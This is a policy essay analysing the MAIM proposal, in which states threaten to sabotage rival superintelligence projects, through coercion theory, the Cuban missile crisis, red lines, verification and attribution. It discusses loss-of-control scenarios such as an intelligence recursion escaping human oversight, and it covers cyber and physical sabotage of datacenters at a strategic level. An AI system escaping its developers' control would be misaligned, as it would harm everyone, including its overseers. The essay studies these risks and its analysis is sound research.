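# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a Problem of Coercive Diplomacy

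## What MAIM proposes and what a coercive threat requires

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a standoff in which states expect their rivals to sabotage any artificial intelligence project that threatens their survival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) coined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* and argued that the leading AI powers are already in one or close to it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They examine what governments will do when they see a rival getting near superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

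The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and the three authors present MAIM as deterrence, a threat that keeps a rival from starting something. But AI programs are already running, so the threat may have to make a rival stop. Cold War strategists thought this was harder than keeping an opponent from starting, and they worked out in some detail what each kind of threat needs to work.

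### The argument

Any state that watches a rival approach superintelligence has two reasons to fear for its survival. If the rival keeps control, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the system to speed up all military innovation, perhaps enough to give the rival a "strategic monopoly", in which even nuclear weapons no longer protect other states. Their examples include sensors that reveal where submarines hide and missile defenses good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. If the rival loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the rival.

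*Superintelligence Strategy* presents an "intelligence recursion" as its most worrying scenario. This is fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state running this process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that leaders afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

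The next step is that AI projects are easy to sabotage. No current defense protects an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, Hendrycks and colleagues write. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal insiders could still get at it. A rival could also strike while the builders were at work. (How much delay sabotage would really buy is a separate dispute.)

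Because states fear a rival's superintelligence and can easily sabotage its development, *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that they will threaten sabotage and carry it out if they must. A government that wants an AI monopoly would hold back because it would have to assume that someone will cripple its project before it is finished, and a single alarmed rival is enough to do so. According to the paper, the resulting stalemate would postpone superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations, since states need only recognize the situation they are in.

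That last step requires more than vulnerable datacenters, which only give a rival the means to do harm. The vulnerable state must also know which projects to avoid and believe that restraint will keep it safe.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM as an alternative to both a U.S. Manhattan Project for superintelligence and a voluntary moratorium. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, suggested such a project in 2024, but they think China would move to stop it rather than wait for the result. They also doubt that a moratorium would hold, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the pause and states will renege on treaties without some threat of force. They propose MAIM as that threat. It covers only great powers; for terrorists and small pariah states, they rely on keeping advanced chips and models out of reach.

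### The ladder, and the advice that goes with it

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack" and arranges the options on an escalation ladder, from least to most severe. The five rungs are espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacenters or the plants that power them, and broader hostilities, in which the attacker attacks or threatens targets unrelated to AI. The paper compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. It considers physical attacks probably unnecessary.

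Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their own defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. By analogy, they propose that states agree not to harden their datacenters. Each side should also know the other's escalation ladder and its readiness to climb it, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a wider war. Datacenters should be far from cities. Inspections would let rivals distinguish a destabilizing project (one that could give a state dominance or escape human control) from a datacenter that runs consumer AI services, and they suggest that AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report a verdict without exposing secrets. They also want states to build up their cyberattack capabilities so that they have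 less need of missiles. They do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will end in a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with negotiated sharing of the benefits.

The case for MAIM combines a forecast with advice, and a reader can accept either without the other. The forecast is that MAIM is the "default regime", which will arise because states fear each other and sabotage is easy. The advice is to maintain it and make it safer. A reader could find the forecast plausible but think the resulting world so dangerous that governments should harden their datacenters to get out of it. It is also possible to doubt that states will drift into MAIM and still want them to build it on purpose.

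*Superintelligence Strategy* is not entirely consistent about whether MAIM already exists. The abstract says MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, while an appendix calls it a dynamic that "may soon exist". The same appendix denies advocating attacks on foreign AI facilities and compares the paper's position to that of analysts who described MAD without wanting a nuclear war. This denial fits the paper's forecast better than its advice, because recommending a larger arsenal of cyberattacks means recommending preparation for attacks, even if the hope is never to launch them.

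### Where the nuclear analogy gives way

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, even though retaliating would save nobody. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that the prospect of a hundred million deaths is terrifying but cannot physically stop an attack. If the threat works, it is because the other side thinks about the retaliation before attacking.

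A threatened state must carry out a maiming attack before its rival has a working superintelligence, because by then sabotage may be too late or impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "preventive sabotage" in their abstract and to a "retaliatory response" in their conclusion, but their argument requires the attack to be preventive.

A nuclear attack is hard to miss, and a state can avoid retaliation by not launching one. A government considering a maiming attack must instead guess what an unfinished AI project will become, so it may wreck something harmless or wait too long. "Superintelligence Strategy" cites a closer nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb, but did not go ahead.

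MAIM's proponents describe it as adding a vulnerability to the nuclear one, not as replacing MAD. A state considering a strike on a nuclear power's datacenters would therefore still have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation.

### Coercion and brute force

Schelling distinguishes brute force, by which a state takes or destroys what it wants to regardless of what the enemy decides, from coercion, which threatens harm and succeeds only if the enemy gives way. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that military officers tend to dislike this idea because it makes them depend on the enemy's cooperation, even if unwilling. The same weapon can serve either purpose, but its use is coercive only when the victim knows what the attacker wants and believes that compliance will bring relief.

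Sabotage of an AI project could be either brute force or coercion. It is brute force if the state only wants to ruin a rival's training run, and the rival doesn't need to understand what happened. Covert sabotage is awkward to use for coercion. Hendrycks and colleagues favor it partly because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, but engineers who blame bad luck won't know that a rival is threatening them. An attack that nobody notices can only cause delay, although a general expectation of sabotage might still discourage a government from starting a project.

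A related distinction is between threats of denial, which would make the forbidden action fail, and threats of punishment, which would impose harm beyond that failure. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, draws a similar contrast between a defense that can block an invader and one that can only make the invasion too damaging to the invader. MAD relies on punishment. Most of the MAIM ladder is denial, since the attacker aims at the project itself, and punishment enters clearly only at the top, with threats to other assets. Denial has the advantage that carrying out the threat achieves something even if the rival never gives in. For the same reason, it easily turns into brute force, because a state able to disable the project at will may see little point in bargaining over it.

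### Deterrence, compellence and coercive diplomacy

Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make an opponent act, as opposed to deterrence, which is meant to keep him from acting. A state that deters can set up its defenses and wait, indefinitely if the opponent never acts. A state that compels usually has to start something itself and keep it up until the opponent acts, so it needs a deadline that gives him enough time to comply but not so much that he has no reason to. It also has to say how far he must go, because "go back" is less definite than "stop where you are." Complying is also more humiliating under compellence, because a government that dismantles something under threat has visibly backed down, whereas one that never crosses a line can say it never meant to.

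Deterrent and compellent threats both need an assurance, a promise that the target will not be punished if it complies. In deterrence this promise is mostly implicit, and each day without punishment confirms it. In compellence, the threatening state has to convince the target that it will not make further demands once the first is met, which is hard to show in advance.

A threat meant to make a state stop something it is already doing falls between deterrence and compellence, though Schelling considers it much like compellence, especially in its timing. A demand to halt an existing AI program falls into this middle category. A demand never to begin an intelligence recursion, made before anyone has begun one, looks more like deterrence.

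The political scientist Alexander George, in *Forceful Persuasion* (1992), preferred the narrower idea of coercive diplomacy to compellence. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, his longer 1994 study with Simons, defines it as the defensive use of threats, or of limited force, to persuade an opponent to stop or undo an action. Compellence includes threats made by an extortionist as well as those made to protect his victim, but George and Simons exclude extortion, which they call blackmail. They also found "compellence" too closely tied to threats, and wanted room for persuasion and compromise. If the coercer uses force at all, it uses just enough to show that more could follow. An overt cyberattack on one facility, coupled with a clear demand, might serve that purpose, but a campaign to destroy every large datacenter would not.

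Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, doubts that George's definition can rely much on the word "defensive", since the parties themselves will disagree about who is defending what. He also shows that the framework fits Hitler's successive demands in the 1930s quite well. The same disagreement would arise over AI. A country with a leading AI program can say that it is doing research on its own soil and that the state threatening its datacenters is the aggressor. The threatening state can answer that the research will overturn the balance of power. George's definition does not settle which of them is right, so applying it to MAIM means provisionally accepting the threatening state's view.

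To turn the general idea into a strategy, George and Simons say, a government must decide four things:

- which action the opponent must take, stop or undo;
- whether to hurry him, and by what means;
- which punishment will follow a refusal, and what will make the threat believable and strong enough;
- what inducements, if any, to offer him in return.

The choices depend on one another. A larger demand makes the opponent resist more, so the coercer needs a stronger threat or a better offer.

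Levy defines the resulting variants. An ultimatum has an explicit demand, a time limit and a strong, credible threat. A tacit ultimatum leaves at least one of these implicit. In try-and-see, the coercer makes a demand without a deadline or explicit threat, typically taking one limited step and waiting to see its effect. In a gradual turning of the screw, the coercer warns from the outset that it will increase pressure in steps. Carrot and stick combines a threat with an inducement. A MAIM ladder that both sides know in advance comes closest to the gradual turning of the screw. A state that ran one covert operation and waited to see the effect before considering another would be practicing try-and-see, whatever its stated doctrine.

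George and Simons examined seven American attempts at coercive diplomacy and counted two clear successes (Laos in 1961–62 and Cuba in 1962), three clear failures (Japan in 1941, Vietnam in 1965 and Iraq in 1990–91) and two ambiguous results. Seven cases with the same coercer cannot yield a success rate. Levy adds that the study includes only cases in which a government had already chosen the strategy, so it may underrate the conditions that led to that choice. George himself said that the abstract model could not predict outcomes, so it is more useful as a checklist.

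### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba despite American warnings. In Schelling's account, deterrence had failed and President Kennedy had to compel the Soviets to withdraw them. He started with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. It could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it left the next move to Moscow, whose ships had to turn back or risk a clash with the U.S. Navy. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons 1971), the first edition of the later study, classifies this opening move as try-and-see.

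Work on the missile sites continued. On Saturday, October 27, a missile brought down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba, and Kennedy feared that another loss would push him into reprisals he could not control. That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. All four of George's variables were now present. Kennedy's demand was limited to the removal of the missiles and did not include Castro's removal or an end to Soviet influence on the island. Robert Kennedy conveyed urgency by asking for a commitment by the next day. He threatened that the Americans would remove the missiles if the Soviets did not. The inducements were a pledge not to invade Cuba and, according to the U.S. State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a private indication that American Jupiter missiles would soon leave Turkey, provided this was not part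 of a public settlement. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the following morning. The Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, and in 1966 Schelling could still mention a bargain over them only as a widespread suspicion.

George and colleagues thought the lesson people drew, that firmness wins, was dangerous. Their evidence suggests that Kennedy would not have ordered an immediate air strike if Khrushchev had refused. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, meant to recommend a tighter blockade first. George and Simons attribute much of the success to the modest demand and the concessions, which gave Khrushchev less reason to resist.

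Kennedy's demand was also unusually simple. Schelling observed that Washington knew exactly what it wanted, that the Soviets were able to do it, and that it was fairly clear how long it would take and how to check it. The MAIM ladder describes what might happen to a government's datacenters, but not exactly what the government would have to stop doing.

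## What the threatened state is asked to do

Hendrycks and colleagues make at least four demands of a state with an advanced AI program, at different points in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The state must not start an intelligence recursion (fully autonomous AI research), and must stop any it has already started. It must also let rivals inspect its datacenters, and must not harden them against attack. The paper treats all of these demands as deterrence, though some require the state to act rather than refrain from acting.

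| Demand | In Schelling's terms | In George's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Do not start an intelligence recursion | Deterrence | Deterrence |
| Stop a recursion that is already running | Compellence, or close to it | Coercive diplomacy of the mildest type |
| Admit inspectors | Compellence | No exact match: neither stopping nor undoing |
| Do not harden datacenters | Deterrence, or compellence once building has begun | Deterrence, then a demand to stop or undo |

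The ban on starting a recursion looks like the simplest demand. Schelling observed that "Do nothing" is simple and "Do something" ambiguous, and a state that has never run a recursion can comply by continuing not to run one. The demand for inspection is the vaguest. It resembles "Cooperate", one of Schelling's examples of an open-ended demand, because a government that agrees to be transparent still has to find out how many sites its rival wants to inspect, how often, and how much of the code it wants to see.

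A rival that detects hardening early can ask the state to stop building, but once the bunker is finished it has to ask the state to abandon it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, think that a state which hardens its projects despite warnings confirms its belligerent intentions. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is less alarmed. He counts hardening among the ordinary ways to discourage an attack, and notes that most such protection adds little offensive power that could frighten a rival. Under MAIM, though, protection is alarming in itself because it takes away the rival's means of stopping a recursion later, even though the government may be hardening only because it fears sabotage.

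Even the ban on recursion is not absolute, since Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a slow, supervised recursion eventually. The demand is therefore closer to a ban on fast or unilateral recursion than to a permanent ban, and somebody has to decide what counts as slow. Elsewhere they describe the trigger for sabotage more loosely. Superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", they write, and one alarmed rival is enough to bring on sabotage. A country could trigger it just by having better AI companies, and to be safe it would have to satisfy its most nervous rival.

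### Stopping, undoing and changing a government

George ranks the demands of coercive diplomacy by how much they require of the opponent. In Type A, the mildest, the opponent must stop short of his goal. In Type B, he must undo what he has done. In Type C, he must change his government, and George and Simons warn that such a demand may no longer be defensive.

Larger demands meet more resistance because the opponent has more to lose. They can also put the coercer at a disadvantage, because if it asks for more than its own important interests require, the opponent will care more about the outcome than the coercer does. Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that a coercer wants to get the largest concession it can and to avoid war, but that asking for more makes war more likely.

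However, the outcomes of George and Simons's seven cases do not follow the ranking. The two successes were Laos, a Type A case, and Cuba, a Type B case, and the three failures also include both types. The only Type C case, Nicaragua, had an ambiguous outcome.

Laos and Vietnam suggest why the type of demand explains so little. Kennedy's demand in 1961 and Johnson's in 1965 were both of the mildest type, but Johnson's required North Vietnam to give up far more. Kennedy wanted a cease-fire in Laos, which North Vietnam could accept without giving up its main aim of uniting Vietnam. Johnson wanted North Vietnam to stop its campaign in the South, which meant giving up that aim when success looked close.

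A demand to halt a recursion could be like the one in 1965. The government would only have to stop, but MAIM assumes that a recursion might bring lasting dominance, and a government that believes this would be giving up a great deal. A recursion that runs for a month before it stops may also have produced better models already, and a frightened rival might demand that those be deleted too. The government would then have to undo what it had done, and a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a missile.

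### Where the line would fall

David Abecassis sets three tests for a red line in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see it cross, and the two must be able to communicate clearly about where the line is. Abecassis applies these tests to an example from a post by Hendrycks on X, in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. Hendrycks expected this process to take months and thought a rival could notice and disrupt it.

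Abecassis doubts that this line passes the test. AI already helps researchers, and he expects each new model to speed them up a little more, so no particular day marks the start of autonomous research. A state could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Schelling calls this "salami tactics" and illustrates it with a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth a quarrel.

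The line is also very close to the danger. Abecassis thinks that a recursion might move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond, and that waiting for one to begin means reacting about as late as possible. But an earlier line, drawn at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would also cover ordinary products, because a model that programs better is probably also better at AI research. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can keep improving it after its main training.

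He therefore suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Rivals could monitor these more easily. States would then have to forgo advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want them to keep competing in AI short of a bid for dominance. By George's reasoning, such a large demand would meet more resistance.

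A company might let AI systems lead a quarter of its research one year and half the next, with people still supervising. This would not yet meet the definition of a recursion in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But a rival that wanted to act before research became fully autonomous would have to choose a threshold, perhaps 50% or 80%, and no threshold is an obvious choice. If automation moved quickly, the company might pass the threshold while governments were still negotiating over it.

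The rival would also depend on the company for the figure, because an outsider could not easily measure how much of a lab's research is led by AI systems. A company that expected sabotage once the figure reached 50% would have good reason to keep its estimate secret or to count in a way that kept it low.

### Whether a vague line is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable line. They argue that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on its own. They say most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

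Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Laws also rely on inexact words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has too many competing definitions to work as a threshold. They expect governments to start with a vague line and sharpen it through continuing talks.

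Schelling's work gives some support for leaving a threat imprecise. He thought an opponent would be less tempted to exploit loopholes if the threatening side had a reputation for sometimes reacting when it didn't have to. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that an explicit line may let an opponent safely come right up to it, when a less precise threat might have kept him away.

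But the cyberattack example is an easier case than AI. A state obeys the American threat by not attacking, and it gives up little by staying well away from the line. A state with an AI program approaches the line through ordinary research, so keeping a safe distance means giving up work that its rival might not object to.

Vagueness does more harm once sabotage has begun. Schelling warned that governments tend to dwell on what they will do if an opponent misbehaves and say too little about what would satisfy them. He thought the second message was harder to convey and more important in compellence. Suppose a country's training runs start to fail and a rival tells it why. The rival might want it to halt all automated research, cut it back to last year's level, or only put more people in charge of it. Unless the country knows which of these will end the attacks, it cannot choose to comply.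 So a vague threat may discourage a state from starting a recursion, but it is a poor way to make the state stop one already under way. The talks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would help only if they settled what the target has to do as well as what it must avoid.

Schelling's examples also suggest that the clarity of a demand depends on the activity it prohibits. "None at all" is a clear instruction when a coercer wants an opponent to stop reconnaissance flights, but even that can be unclear when the coercer wants the opponent to stop supporting insurgents, because such support is complex, poorly defined and hard to observe. Automated AI research is more like support for insurgents in these respects.

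### What a rival can see

Even a clear line is of little use if nobody can tell when a state has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold makes this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. He fears that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. He also fears that it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until too late.

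Arnold thinks observers will rely too heavily on what they can count, such as chips and datacenters, when new algorithms or more efficient uses of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it built for considerably less than leading American models cost. Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to catch. The agencies would have to watch at least a dozen American labs, plus others in allied countries. Spying on all of them could cause trouble, because a government cannot easily tell whether a foreign spy is checking on its progress or stealing its research.

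Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to critics who would prefer a race without MAIM, but it is less helpful to a government attempting coercion, which has to know whether its target has complied.

Hendrycks and colleagues trust computing power more than Arnold does as a guide to AI capabilities. They call it the most robust tracker of those capabilities, and report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Individual models can still be exceptions, such as R1, whose developers partly credited better algorithms. A rival that judged a secret project by its chips alone could badly underestimate it.

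R1 also weakens the case for the earlier red lines that MIRI proposes. A limit on computing power is easier to check than a limit on automated research, but a project could stay under it and still advance through better algorithms. The limit might slow the project, but rivals would learn little from it about how far the project had got.

### Proof of compliance

The United States could check that Soviet missiles had left Cuba. A halt to a recursion is harder to verify, because a datacenter running AI researchers may look from outside much like one that serves customers. A rival could probably tell if the whole site shut down, but demanding that would also mean demanding an end to commercial AI services. Without inspectors, the rival may have to choose between demanding only a halt to the recursion, which it could not check, and demanding a full shutdown.

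Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspection. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a recursion it cannot detect, and under this plan it can detect one only after the threat has worked. He thinks the state would first have to threaten something else, such as assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. Threatened states would have reason to resist this as blackmail, and he would want any resulting transparency to be closely scrutinized.

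Espionage offers another way out of the circle. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as "remarkably lax", so a government might learn enough by spying to make a first threat, then use that threat to get inspectors in. The target would then face sabotage for refusing inspectors, whether or not it was running a recursion. This line is useful because everyone can see a refusal, but a state protecting ordinary commercial or military secrets might refuse as firmly as one hiding a recursion.

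Such secrets are a serious obstacle. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and it is used throughout both sectors of the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors verifying limits on a large AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, which could expose military weaknesses as well as trade secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman had already described a general conflict between transparency and security in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), which Hendrycks and colleagues cite on this point.

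Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance by running the two on separate hardware. That might make weapons easier to monitor, but it would do much less to reveal a recursion, which could happen inside a commercial lab and produce no weapon until later.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, which might protect a lab's secrets because they could examine code and commands on site and report only a verdict, whereas a human inspector would remember what he had seen. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible, while AI Frontiers' critique objects to relying on tools that do not yet exist. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting system and believe that it had seen everything. They would also still have to agree on a red line, because the system would need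 a definition of a destabilizing model before it could give a verdict.

One clean inspection report would not be enough, because a state that halts an intelligence recursion can keep its models and start again later. Schelling noted that when compliance means sustained good behavior, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can renew. For AI this probably means years of inspections on behalf of a government that has threatened to cripple the site.

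## Whether the threat is credible and urgent

A government will halt a project or admit inspectors under threat of sabotage only if it thinks the sabotage would work and its rival would carry it out. It also needs a reason to give in now rather than later.

### How much sabotage would achieve

The case for MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to sabotage. Besides datacenters, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the supply chain for advanced chips, which they think powerful states could block for months or years. But a state can badly damage a project without stopping it.

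David Abecassis of MIRI thinks sabotage would probably only slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved copy. An attack on the hardware has to reach a large share of the chips, which may be of different makes and belong to different companies. Operators who spot the attack can also turn off the power. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

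If an AI project lost 11% of its chips, could not replace them, and progressed in proportion to the number it had left, work planned for 12 months would take about 13 and a half. To double the time, the saboteur would have to disable half the chips and keep them disabled. Corrupting a training run might delay the project more, because the developers would lose everything since the last uncorrupted copy, and the loss would grow each week that nobody noticed.

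Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research institute RAND raise a different problem with missiles in their response to the MAIM proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, an objection Mazarr repeats in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja picture far fewer targets, since they think frontier AI needs datacenters too large and too hot to hide easily.

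Both descriptions could be accurate, for different projects. If a recursion can run only at a few giant sites, an attacker has few targets. If it can move among ordinary commercial datacenters, the attacker may need to hit hundreds of them at about the same time. Destroying the chips that run a trained model also does not destroy the model if the developers keep a copy of its files elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer methods if the threat applied only to the most dangerous ones. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to buy time, but the time is worth more to some states than to others. A country six months behind the leader could use a six-month delay to catch up, while one with no leading AI program would mostly wait longer for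 the same result.

If both sides sabotage each other, the gap between them may hardly change. Abecassis reports that this often happens in tabletop exercises about an AI race, where the United States and China covertly disrupt each other's projects and both keep advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he calls his sample limited. Root (2026) reaches a similar result with game theory in another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in his model, meaning roughly that neither side would do better by changing course alone, and preemptive strikes make the situation less stable. His result depends on the payoffs he assigns to each outcome, but both the model and the exercises suggest that sabotage can become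 routine without making either side stop.

### Whether a government would go through with it

A state that can carry out an attack may still be afraid to do so. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this the biggest problem with MAIM's threats. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance through AI to risking nuclear war.

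Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same sort of American warning as evidence that deterrence can work without an exact red line. But the example also creates a problem for their argument, because a power plant that supplies a datacenter may also supply a city. The better the American warning works, the harder it is to believe a Chinese threat to attack that plant.

Governments are most willing to use the mildest measures. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. Missile strikes might do much more damage, but a target has more reason to doubt they will happen. Abecassis thinks an escalation ladder could narrow this gap in credibility, because each step an attacker takes makes the next one easier to believe.

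Climbing the escalation ladder also moves the coercer from denial toward punishment. Abecassis argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, a state determined to finish it will probably accept the delay, and the coercer will have to threaten something else that state values. Strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment. An attack on ports or banks harms people who have nothing to do with AI and makes it hard for their government not to retaliate. Moving from datacenters to such targets therefore makes refusal more painful, but it also makes the threat more dangerous for the coercer to carry out.

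Rehman and colleagues also worried about mistakes. They wrote that each side would study the other's AI programs with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A threat can be too credible, because a government that believes its rival will strike at the first alarming sign has reason to hide its work or to strike first.

A government's will to act also depends on what it believes about AI. In early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that either power was thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, AI was also among the subjects for Xi Jinping's visit to the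 White House in September 2026. The two governments could discuss AI at a summit and still threaten each other's datacenters, but at least one of them would first have to see the danger differently.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect this change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and simulations suggest it would matter. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game whose players act for governments and other participants in an AI race. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. Belief in a large first-mover advantage made participants more willing to consider destabilizing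 options.

Players of such games know that the subject is transformative AI, and they lose nothing if they start a war. The games are therefore better evidence that fear of falling behind makes force attractive than that a real government would be afraid enough to use it.

### Secret sabotage and attribution

A state that fears retaliation can act in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some cyberattacks leave few visible signs and could badly disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". Such attacks are close to ideal if the aim is to disrupt the project by brute force.

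But a state that sabotages in secret makes no demand, even if the target notices the sabotage. Engineers who find an intrusion may suspect several governments, and even if they guess the right one, they won't know whether it wants a halt, an inspection or just more time for its own program.

Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence worked partly because a state under nuclear attack would know whom to hit in return. They fear that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods, or run an attack with no clear operator, so that nobody could tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges MAIM as if it were a form of retaliation. They argue that states would disrupt a project because it threatened them, not in answer to an attack, and that the risk of disruption can discourage a project even if its owners couldn't identify the saboteur.

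This reply is sound as an account of deterrence by denial. A government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, even if it doesn't know which rival will make it fail. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use escalating attacks to communicate growing discomfort, and say that early attacks can signal that a rival has crossed a line. The target cannot respond to such a signal unless it knows who sent it.

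An anonymous attacker also cannot assure its target that the attacks will stop if the target complies. If China and Russia were both sabotaging an American lab, and Washington slowed the lab's work to satisfy China, the Russian attacks might continue and Washington might conclude that China had broken its word. Attribution therefore matters much more when a state is deciding whether to comply with a demand than when it is deciding whether a project is worth starting.

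A saboteur could stay hidden from the public and admit its role privately to the target. This would keep some of the advantages of Robert Kennedy's talk with Dobrynin, since the target could give way without publicly backing down. But the saboteur would lose its deniability toward the government most likely to retaliate. It might also have to prove its claim by revealing something about the damage, which would help the target find and repair it.

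### What cyberattacks have won from governments

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan described this difficulty in "The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace" (2017). A state can display a missile without losing it, but once it demonstrates secret access to a computer network, the defender can cut off that access. The effects of a cyberattack are also hard to predict and often temporary. Borghard and Lonergan concluded that cyber operations have limited value for coercion.

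The historical record also suggests that states seldom change their policies because somebody has broken into their computers. For their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness assembled a dataset of nearly 200 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Roughly one in 20 produced a concession. Many of the operations were espionage or harassment and came with no clear demand, so this figure is not a success rate for cyber threats.

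AI may make this record out of date. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks the main limit has been a shortage of experts, which AI will relieve. If so, a future campaign could reach many more of a project's systems than Stuxnet did, although the defenders would have AI too. Greater reach would make sabotage more effective as brute force, but the target still wouldn't learn from the attacks what it had to do to make them stop.

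### A ladder or a deadline

A threat can be believable and still give the target no reason to hurry. MAIM's escalation ladder is a "gradual turning of the screw", which, unlike an ultimatum, sets no deadline.

Gradual pressure lets a coercer find out whether milder measures are enough and show resolve through actions. But the target can use the time between steps to protect its datacenters, move work elsewhere or finish building superintelligence. Each cyberattack also reveals a weakness that the target can fix. Mazarr points out that a state reaching superintelligence before its rival strikes could prevent the strike.

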